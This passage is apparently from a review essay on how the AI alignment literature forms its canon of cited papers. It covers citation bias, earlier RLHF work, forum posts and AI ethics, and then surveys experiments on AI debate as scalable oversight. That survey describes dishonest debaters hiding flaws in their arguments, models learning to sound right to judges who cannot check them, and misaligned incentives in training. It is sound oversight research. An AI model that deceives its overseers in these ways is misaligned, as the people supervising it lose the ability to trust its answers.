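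Copying can also change what readers believe about the evidence. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the citations behind a claim about the cause of a muscle disease. Authors rarely cited the papers that weakened the claim, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that an invalid finding matters little if nobody takes it up, but can use up years of effort and money if a field accepts it. Its example is the belief that stress causes ulcers.

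The core alignment papers mostly make proposals, so later accounts are most likely to distort what each paper proposed. For example, accounts of recursive reward modelling conflict, and some writers cite *Concrete Problems* for a broader definition of scalable oversight than the one it gives. Nothing yet suggests distortion as serious as in Greenberg's case.

### Reviewers and colleagues

An author may add a reference because a reviewer will expect to see it. Chu and Evans argue that reviewers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to work they already know, so authors frame their papers around familiar references, and ideas that don't fit a familiar category become harder to publish. This is plausible at large machine-learning conferences, where the reviewer of a paper on debate may work in another area. But Chu and Evans tested their theory on citation data, which don't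 show how reviewers judged the papers.

Comparing the first public version of a paper with the version a conference accepts could test whether reviewers' expectations matter. If they do, authors should add standard references more often than they remove them. *The Oversight Game* added one core paper and dropped another in revision, so it isn't evidence either way.

Personal connections also affect which papers get cited. People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through a network of co-authors. The rate was highest, at 9.8%, when the citation supported their own argument. In a young field with few authors, such citations could give a paper the early lead that cumulative advantage then magnifies. *Concrete Problems* had four citations from other core papers by the end of 2018. In the urn model, four extra citations would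 turn an even start into a 5 to 1 lead.

But most later lists of oversight methods leave out the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which came out in the same month in 2016 and also had four citations from the core papers. Support from well-connected authors was evidently not enough to get a paper onto those lists. The paper's subject, how a robot can learn a person's preferences in a shared game, was also further from the problem those lists address.

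### Language models that suggest references

Researchers increasingly use language models to find papers and draft literature reviews. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers by hiding the references in their introductions and asking it to suggest replacements. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

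*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference for highly cited work in 274,951 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers in many fields. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT wrote literature reviews in ten areas of environmental science and also favoured older, highly cited papers from well-known journals.

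Liu and colleagues also compared citations by purpose. They removed whole citation sentences from their 1,746 papers and had six models each write a replacement and choose the references. The models' choices had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers that people had cited for the same kind of purpose. This bias toward highly cited papers was strongest when a citation supported a claim. It was much smaller when a citation marked a contrast, and for two models it disappeared, but in these cases all six models chose work that was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's choices.

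The models were also less critical. Contrasting citations made up 11 to 17% of their total, compared with 19% of people's. When a person had written a contrasting citation, the models replaced it with a supportive one in 12 to 31% of cases. Letting GPT-5.1 search the web made little difference.

An alignment researcher who asked such a model for background on scalable oversight would probably get the core papers, and perhaps a kinder account of them than a specialist would give. But when Kusumegi and five co-authors (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints, they found that scientists who adopted language models for drafting cited more diverse work, including younger and less-cited documents. One explanation for the difference is that the experiments mostly tested what models suggest from memory, whereas scientists also search for papers, choose among them and discard some. People who adopt new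 tools early may also read more widely to begin with.

The experiments also produced conflicting results on the age of references. Algaba, Holst and colleagues found that GPT-4o's references tended to be more recent than people's, while the other studies found a bias toward older ones. The tested models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Hubinger, and then Bowman and colleagues, had grouped the three 2018 alignment proposals together by 2022, before most researchers had a capable AI assistant. So language models did not create this canon, though they may help to maintain it.

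### What happens as fields grow

The broadest evidence on canons comes from Chu and Evans, who analysed about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014. The papers belonged to 241 subjects in Web of Science, a large citation database. For each subject and year, they compared the number of new papers with how citations were distributed. One of the largest subjects, electrical and electronic engineering, changed as follows:

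| New papers a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The leading papers also became harder to displace as fields grew. Chu and Evans compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking a year later. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The predicted correlation rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest fields, annual citations to the most-cited papers did not fall on average, while citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell about 17% a year.

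New papers that reached the top did so faster in larger fields. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a successful paper from 1980 took a median of nine years to enter the most-cited 0.1%. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, it took less than one year, if it got there at all. The share of papers that disrupted earlier work, meaning that later authors tended to cite them without citing their predecessors, fell from 49% in the smaller field to 13% in the larger one.

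Chu and Evans propose that citations gather on a few papers because overloaded readers and reviewers rely on familiar work and because new ideas compete with one another. They compare this competition to dropping sand on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another, and no single grain has much effect.

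Size explains only part of the difference between small and large fields. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare years within the same subject and account for the passage of time. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation between rankings by only 0.09, about as much as the passage of 15 years. A hundredfold increase would raise it by about 0.18, little more than a third of the gap between 0.25 and 0.74. Field size still affects what researchers cite, including experienced ones. When a field is ten times larger, the same author is about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 1%.

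Alignment, with a few thousand papers a year, is smaller than any field in the table. Interpolating between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale gives a correlation of about 0.4 for a field with 3,800 papers a year, so the list of leading papers in such a field should change a good deal each year.

Alignment may not be the right field to measure. Its researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, and the ten conferences in Silva's corpus had roughly 20,000 papers in 2025. If machine learning as a whole overloads reviewers and readers, researchers in a small subfield could cite papers as they would in a large field. But the 2018 proposals were already standard citations by 2022, when alignment research was much smaller, which is evidence against this as the main explanation.

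Chu and Evans mention an alternative that fits alignment research better. A small new field may try several directions before it settles on a productive set of references, which may then support its growth. They say their data can't directly rule this out, but they doubt that a field's first canon could guide it well for many decades. Alignment research in its present form is only about a decade old, so their doubt hardly applies to it. The early start, shared authors and later copying are together enough to explain most of the pattern without any effect of field size.

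### First and best

A more charitable explanation is that these papers stated the problem first and best. Newman agrees that whoever brings a problem to a field's attention deserves credit, even if the paper's details turn out not to matter. He also found later papers with far more citations than his model predicts, which suggests that a paper's content affects how often it is cited. Cumulative advantage doesn't rule out merit either, since a paper may get its early lead because it is good.

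Only some of the core papers can claim to have been first. *Concrete Problems* named scalable oversight but used the term in a narrower sense, and the human preferences paper credits its central idea to earlier groups. The 2018 papers have a stronger claim, because each set out a method for the harder version of the problem.

It is harder to argue that *Concrete Problems* is the best paper to cite, at least on scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues gave a definition in 2022 that matches current usage more closely. Yet in 2026, Overman and Bayati still cited the 2016 paper as the source of the question. They seem to have done so out of habit or to credit it for the name, rather than because it states the question most clearly.

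Newman suggests removing the effect of timing by comparing each paper's citations with those of papers from around the same date. In his data, a 2006 paper with only 63 citations stood out from its contemporaries slightly more than the most-cited paper did, which had 2,623. If the debate paper has about as many citations as other safety papers from spring 2018, being early explains its position. If it has far more, something else is involved, but that could be luck, since equally good papers end up with very different citation counts in the urn model.

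Separating merit from luck requires judging quality independently of reputation. Researchers from a neighbouring field could read short accounts of debate, market making, amplification and other early proposals, with the names, dates and laboratories removed, and rank them by how clearly they state the problem and how promising their methods seem. If the rankings matched the citation counts, merit would be the better explanation. A second group could read the same accounts with the authors and citation counts swapped between them. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) uses this design to test AI search tools, giving the same paper the details of a more or less prestigious one. If readers' rankings followed the swapped details, reputation would be strongly influencing their judgements.

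## What the canon leaves out

Some of the work missing from the alignment canon is older and uses different terms. Some appeared in places that citation databases rarely cover, and some came from people who publish at different conferences.

An earlier test of a reference was to delete it and see what breaks. The test for missing work is to imagine that the paper's authors had known about it and cited it. They might have changed their method or conclusions, or they might only have added a line of acknowledgement.

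### Earlier work under other names

People trained machines on human feedback long before 2017. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches an agent and scores its behaviour as it acts. The agent learns to predict these scores and chooses actions it expects to score well. If the agent acts too fast for the person to score every step, TAMER spreads each score over the last few actions, as *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) explains.

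Other groups used comparisons. In papers from 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues trained agents on a person's preferences between whole attempts at a task. By 2017 there was enough such research for Christian Wirth and colleagues to write a 46-page survey, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's, and that they closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues in how they asked for feedback. Wilson's experiments had used simulated feedback rather than human feedback. The 2017 paper's own contribution was scale. Akrour's method had handled bodies with four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and relied on hand-designed features, while the 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom. By showing people short clips instead of whole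 attempts, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

Later authors often cited the 2017 paper but not the earlier work it built on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, names TAMER as one of the first similar methods, but calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference". Researchers who study interactive learning have a different canon. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) lists three foundational frameworks: TAMER, COACH, and learning from preferences. The two groups also describe the 2017 method's origins differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) calls the method "TAMER-inspired", whereas Christiano and colleagues considered TAMER less similar to their algorithm than Akrour's work was.

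Adding these references to most papers on scalable oversight would change only whom the papers credit. An author who needs a working version of RLHF has to use the 2017 version or a later one. Robot learning from demonstration, which dominates CSET's reward-learning clusters, is even easier to leave out because it requires a person who can show the robot what to do, while scalable oversight concerns tasks that people can't even judge reliably.

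COACH is an exception. Its inventors, who published it in January 2017, started from the observation that people's feedback depends on what the learner already does. Trainers praise an improvement, then stop praising it once it becomes routine. COACH therefore interprets feedback as the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and V(s) is what it can expect from its current behaviour. If an action leads to 5 points and the agent averages 3, the trainer's feedback is +2. Once the agent averages 5, the same action gets 0. TAMER assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour, so it would treat +2 and 0 as noisy measurements of the same quantity and estimate a value in between.

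If a team collects ratings on a scale for months while its model improves, the raters' standards may shift, and the learned reward could end up mixing several of them. Comparisons avoid most of this problem, because someone who judges two clips side by side probably holds both to the same standard. Knowing about COACH would give a team that uses ratings a reason to collect its data differently.

The same tradition also includes evidence on whether people can supervise behaviour they can't produce. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2018 study in which agents trained on human feedback outperformed their trainers. But the simulated backflips of 2017 had already shown much the same thing, so citing the study would add one more supporting reference.

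### Work that stayed on forums

Four of the five core papers are preprints, so work can enter the canon without formal peer review. Work that is hard to find and cite might be left out. Google Scholar indexes preprints and counts their citations, but it misses most forum posts. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* (2023) said there was no easy way to cite posts from either site in an academic paper. These obstacles affect theory most, since Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work as preprints.

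Turning a forum post into a preprint takes effort, and moderators may still reject it. Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure can fail once someone optimises for it began as a forum post. He and David Manheim expanded it into a preprint in 2018, which had more than 50 citations by 2022. Issa Rice wrote a post about the case for agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how an ideal one would reason. Writing the post took under 20 hours, and turning it into a preprint took 89. arXiv's moderators rejected Neel Nanda's study of how a small network learned arithmetic because it was a blog post, then rejected it again after he had reformatted it as a paper.

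Much of agent foundations would make no difference to a paper on oversight. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, first appeared in 2018 as a series of forum posts on how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. Citing it would not change Overman and Bayati's penalty or their test on 300 programming tasks.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center released online in 2021, is harder to set aside. Paul Christiano is one of its authors. It addresses how to train a model to report what it knows rather than what its human judge would believe, since both kinds of report can score equally well in training. Anyone who trains a model on a judge's verdicts has this problem, whether the verdicts come from debate, amplification or plain RLHF.

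Hubinger's market making proposal shows that a forum post can sometimes get into the canon. He put his overview of 11 proposals on arXiv but left market making on the forum. It still appears in several of the lists compared earlier, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* cites it. About 35 other forum posts and comments link to it, the most recent from August 2026, but a citation database would count none of them.

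In *AI Safety via Market Making* (2020), Hubinger describes the method for yes-or-no questions as follows:

1. A model, M, predicts the probability that a person will answer yes at the end of the process.
2. A second model, the adversary, produces the argument that will move this prediction furthest.
3. M sees the argument and predicts again, and the cycle repeats until the prediction stops changing.
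4. The developers keep M and discard the adversary.

If M's prediction is pₜ before an argument and pₜ₊₁ after it, the adversary's reward is |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|. An argument that moves the prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 earns 0.3. Once M can predict the person's final view, the adversary can earn no more reward. The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market, in which M sets the price and the adversary is a trader who can profit by changing it. Both models must optimize only for the current step, or the adversary could collect more reward by releasing its information in small pieces.

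Hubinger argues that debate finds what a person would believe after hearing the best case for two answers, while market making finds what the person would believe after hearing every persuasive argument. A reader objected in the comments that debate can handle harder questions. Suppose a person has to add up 1,024 numbers but can check only the sum of two at a time. A debate can halve the list each round, as in the prime-counting example, so ten rounds are enough. In market making, the person has to build the answer from sums they have checked, which takes about a thousand steps.

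Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite M's own predictions for each half. The reader answered that the person would then have to trust predictions they couldn't check, and that M might justify its answers with circular reasoning. They did not settle the question, and both said they would like to see experiments.

This exchange is useful to a team building a market-making system, but not to an author who only names market making in a list. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) implements market making with language models and presents it as a possible alternative to debate. As late as October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* listed the method as untested on realistic tasks. Leaving market making out of a comparison of oversight methods means testing one fewer alternative, which can affect the conclusions.

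Two groups have tried to give forum research a more formal venue. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes one attempt, a conference journal for conceptual and mathematical alignment work, whose first issue had nine papers and took more than eight months. According to its organisers, academics think alignment researchers reinvent old ideas and ignore earlier literature, while alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. The organisers see a good deal of truth in both complaints.

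In *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* (2026), Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a peer-reviewed journal for research that deserves closer review than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine-learning conference. They promise stable indexing and include scalable oversight in the initial scope. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the debate paper, is on the advisory board.

There is also a case for leaving forum posts out. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026) describes feedback on forums as very uneven, with little expert review except for the most popular work. The comments on market making were unusually good, but an author who cites an obscure post may have to review it alone.

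### AI ethics

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller released *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which measures how far AI safety has separated from AI ethics. They define safety as research on alignment, robustness and long-term risk, and ethics as research on fairness, accountability and present harms.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers, dropped everyone with only one paper, and linked people who had written together.

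In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two. In the detailed results of the conference version, however, this figure is for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher.

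As a baseline, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, and the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the connecting chains. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from the ordinary shape of a co-authorship network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

The 83.1% figure is well above what random labels would produce, but part of it results from the method. A joint paper links its authors and also gives them the same keywords, so two people who always write together will always have the same label. About 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists, so the division among people is also less clean than the figure makes it seem.

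A chain of five or fewer collaborations connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. This suggests that the two communities are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance, but not cut off from each other.

The study is even weaker evidence about citations, because it did not count them, and people can read and cite researchers they would never write with. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy signal. They describe their result as social and institutional separation, not necessarily a lack of shared ideas. They also excluded preprints. Their own reference list includes both *Concrete Problems* and *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that found commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned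 women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

The lesson of *Gender Shades* is to report results for each group separately, which could matter in scalable oversight when a model is trained on human feedback. An average over all raters can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. The lesson would not change a proof about debate, because the proof treats the judge as a mathematical function. Research on fairness also raises the question of who the raters should be, which the core papers mostly leave open. Roytburg and Miller suggest borrowing methods from ethics research for involving affected people in deciding which values a system should follow.

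### Safety engineering and human-computer interaction

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compare three of the problems from the 2016 paper with real failures. Each failure at first seems to fit the definition of its problem, but investigators or critics found causes that the definition doesn't cover.

| Problem | Case | What the 2016 definition misses |
|---|---|---|
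| Safe exploration | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its operator looked at a phone | Managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did; investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture |
| Safe exploration | A Tesla on autopilot crashed in Florida in 2016, killing the driver | The driver could have taken over, but relied too much on the automation |
| Negative side effects | Netflix released viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over privacy | The company chose to take a risk that fell on other people |
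| Scalable oversight | A cancer centre spent $62 million on IBM's Watson, which learned from guidelines and journals instead of patient records | The advice was often too general, and the system couldn't adapt to an important new drug |

Raji and Dobbe draw three lessons. Accidents can come from mistakes in building and maintaining a system as well as from flaws in its design. Researchers should base their list of problems on real cases instead of theory. The people a system affects should have a say in what counts as safe, a decision developers now mostly make themselves.

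Four cases in a short workshop paper can't show how common such failures are, and Raji and Dobbe picked cases that fit the 2016 definitions. *Concrete Problems* covered only accidents that result from poor design, so a distracted driver was outside its scope. But the Uber case is directly relevant to oversight, because the company had a way to supervise its operators and the people responsible seldom used it. A proposal that assumes an attentive judge would need an addition, such as a check on whether the judge is paying attention. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a related argument from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies people and organisations along with the machine.

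Raji and Dobbe explain the Tesla crash with a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley on how people misuse and neglect automation. Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the same paper in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where they argue that amplified oversight is "fundamentally an HCI problem". HCI, or human-computer interaction, is the study of how people use computers. One of its main findings relevant to oversight is that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

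Jain and colleagues used this research to design their experiments. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people without assistance was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the people. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

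They then tried ten kinds of AI assistance for the people who checked the difficult sentences. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict and confidence. They did better when it showed only search results and quotations, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. As people gained practice, however, even this assistance stopped helping, and the kinds that pushed them towards an answer made them do worse.

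Of the omissions here, leaving out research on over-reliance has the clearest effect on what researchers do. That research gave Jain and colleagues a reason to hide the AI's verdict, and hiding it improved the result. The core papers propose many ways for an AI to help a human judge, but an author who knows only those papers has little guidance on which kinds of help people can use without trusting them too much.

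### When a short list is enough

Defenders of the canon usually argue that a short list of references for one problem can't be expected to represent a whole field. This is a good defence of most papers on scalable oversight, which address perhaps a twentieth of safety research and have a page or less for earlier work. It justifies leaving out TAMER, learning from demonstration and most of agent foundations.

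Other communities' lists are partial too. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for research on AI safety, followed references from 11 influential papers to find more, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and acknowledged that this excluded platforms central to some safety researchers. A reader who started with their review would have a very different idea of the field from one who started with the debate paper.

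Lack of space is a weaker defence when the omitted work addresses the same problem. Studies of how people check an AI's answers are research on oversight, wherever they are published, and market making is an oversight proposal by any definition. A paper that tests human judges or compares protocols has little reason to omit them, since it could make room by dropping a background citation.

The short list also fails as an introduction to the whole field. *From Competition to Coordination* begins its review of earlier work with the five problems from 2016, which it calls a "taxonomy of AI safety failure modes" and a "foundational framework". Someone who learned the subject from that paragraph would know about reward hacking and unsafe exploration, but not about the Uber managers who rarely checked on their drivers.

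## What experiments on debate have found since 2018

Irving and colleagues had no measured results for debates in words when they proposed debate in 2018. Researchers have since tested written debates, with both people and AI models as judges. The first two tests found no benefit. Most later tests found some benefit, but in several of these the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

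### Short arguments about a story (2022)

The early tests used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters, plus one to three short quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could look at the passage but had no time to read it all.

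About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hasty and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments added. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions, so the quotations helped but the arguments gave no further benefit. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them.

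One possible reason was that the writers had not answered each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid professional writers to add counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes per judgement and kept only the better-performing half of the judges from a pilot. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments too. These differences were not statistically significant, and a scoring rule that encouraged unsure judges to abstain did not change the conclusion.

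### Hiding the story from the judge (2023 and 2024)

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the questions but took the story away from the judge. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters after each round, and decided when to stop. Each judge's score was

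log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Ending at 90% scored about −0.15 before the penalty, and ending at 50% scored −1. Another round was therefore worthwhile only if the judge expected to learn something from it.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model learns to sound right to someone who can't check its answers. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two methods showed no difference.

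A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues did find a difference with AI debaters (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). They used the same kind of questions, hid the story in the same way and limited each transcript to 900 words. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a second model rated most persuasive.

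| Judges and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much of the gap but not all of it. Khan and colleagues also found that making the models more persuasive made the judge more accurate when they were debaters but less accurate when they were consultants. Debaters did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. This is the best evidence so far for the 2018 proposal's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though only for questions that a quotation can help to settle.

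An opposing debater helps the judge more when the story is hidden from the judge. A judge who hasn't read the story is close to guessing at first, and a consultant arguing for the wrong answer will show only the quotations that support it. An opposing debater can quote the line that settles the question. Because the quotation is certain to be genuine, the judge doesn't need much skill at weighing arguments to benefit from it. Pixels served the same purpose in the 2018 experiment. A judge who has the story can find such lines without help, so the debaters can add little except their reasoning.

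*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes from this pattern that some of debate's gains come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. The 2022 results fit this conclusion, since quotations helped and arguments didn't. However, the 2022 and 2023 results aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 judges also had more rounds, could ask questions and learned the right answer after every debate.

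Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary AI assistant argues for the answer it considers best. A ten-point lead over consultancy therefore can't be taken as debate's advantage over normal practice.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, where the debaters were stronger models than the judge but had no private text. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did not reliably beat a judge who answered the question directly. This makes sense, because no certified quotation can prove that a step in a calculation is wrong. When the debaters disagree about a step, the judge has to work it out, and a judge who can't follow the mathematics has only two confident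 claims to go on. Debate can still help if an error is much easier to check than to find.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even if both are excellent debaters.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is a prime number. If it weren't, it would have a divisor from 2 to 89, so the debater splits the claim into four smaller claims: there is no divisor from 2 to 23, 24 to 45, 46 to 67, or 68 to 89. The opponent knows that 8,051 = 83 × 97 and challenges the last one.

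Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two 300-digit primes that neither debater can find. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing any divisor, so the opponent can know that the claim is false without knowing which range to challenge. If each round halves the range, an opponent who guesses has to be right about a thousand times in a row. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. The judge sees a plausible argument and an opponent who can't fault any part of it, just as the judge would if the argument were sound. The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

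Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have offered two replies. In *doubly-efficient debate* (2023), one debater writes out a calculation step by step, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge has to check only that step. The honest side could win the dispute about the 600-digit number by writing out the quick test. This reply assumes that a manageable calculation exists and that the judge can assess any single step. Many questions that call for expert judgement have no such calculation.

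Their second reply, *prover-estimator debate* (2025), doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The main assumption is that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. The claim about divisors is not stable, because a single false range makes the whole claim false.

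*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the claim is false, so at most 49 support it. If a debater says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must be misreported, and an opponent who checks one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater says that 50 do, perhaps only one is misreported, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

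In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, a debater loses if the opponent can show that an argument is as fragile as the one with 50 papers. Otherwise the opponent picks one part to challenge, the debater splits that part in turn, and a person judges whatever is left after d splits. If the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part at each split, the chance of following the lie all the way down is at least

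(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this chance is 1 in 1,024, so 5,000 repetitions would expose the lie more than 99% of the time. Checking everything in an argument that splits into 99 parts at each of five levels would take about 9.5 billion checks.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and the honest side's winning strategy may depend on how the other side lies. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, prove a guarantee for every individual question, with honesty as the best strategy whatever the opponent does. They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns a yes or no. Further progress would need assumptions about how people judge. The theory also rests on the strong assumption that the person answers the smallest questions correctly.

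Training models to play these games raises problems that the proofs don't cover. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first full version of prover-estimator debate with language models and reinforcement learning, using long-context tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still reported misaligned incentives.

### Oversight across a widening gap (2025)

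In a 2025 study, Joshua Engels and colleagues used chess-style Elo ratings to measure the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. A player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games in 11. They tested four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game.

They were interested in *nested* oversight, in which a model that has passed inspection then oversees a stronger one. Nesting replaces one wide gap between the overseer and the system it oversees with several narrow ones, but the chances of success multiply, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, and the rate fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

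This is good news for debate only in relative terms. A debate experiment's success depends on the gap between the judge and the debaters, and no one can test the gap that matters most, between people and much more capable systems.

### Weak judges with full information (May 2026)

Elasky and colleagues tested debate in the setting where it had done poorly before, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A strong model, the *proposer*, gives an answer and defends it. A second copy of the model, the *critic*, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the *judge*, then decides whether the answer is correct.

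Their version of consultancy has no critic, and the proposer defends its own answer. Earlier baselines were easy to beat because the proposer had to defend an assigned answer.

They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, the average of about 0.82 on the correct answers and 0 on the incorrect ones. This matters because consultancy tends to make judges approve everything.

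The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the answer itself, with consultancy listed first and debate second.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked the answer |
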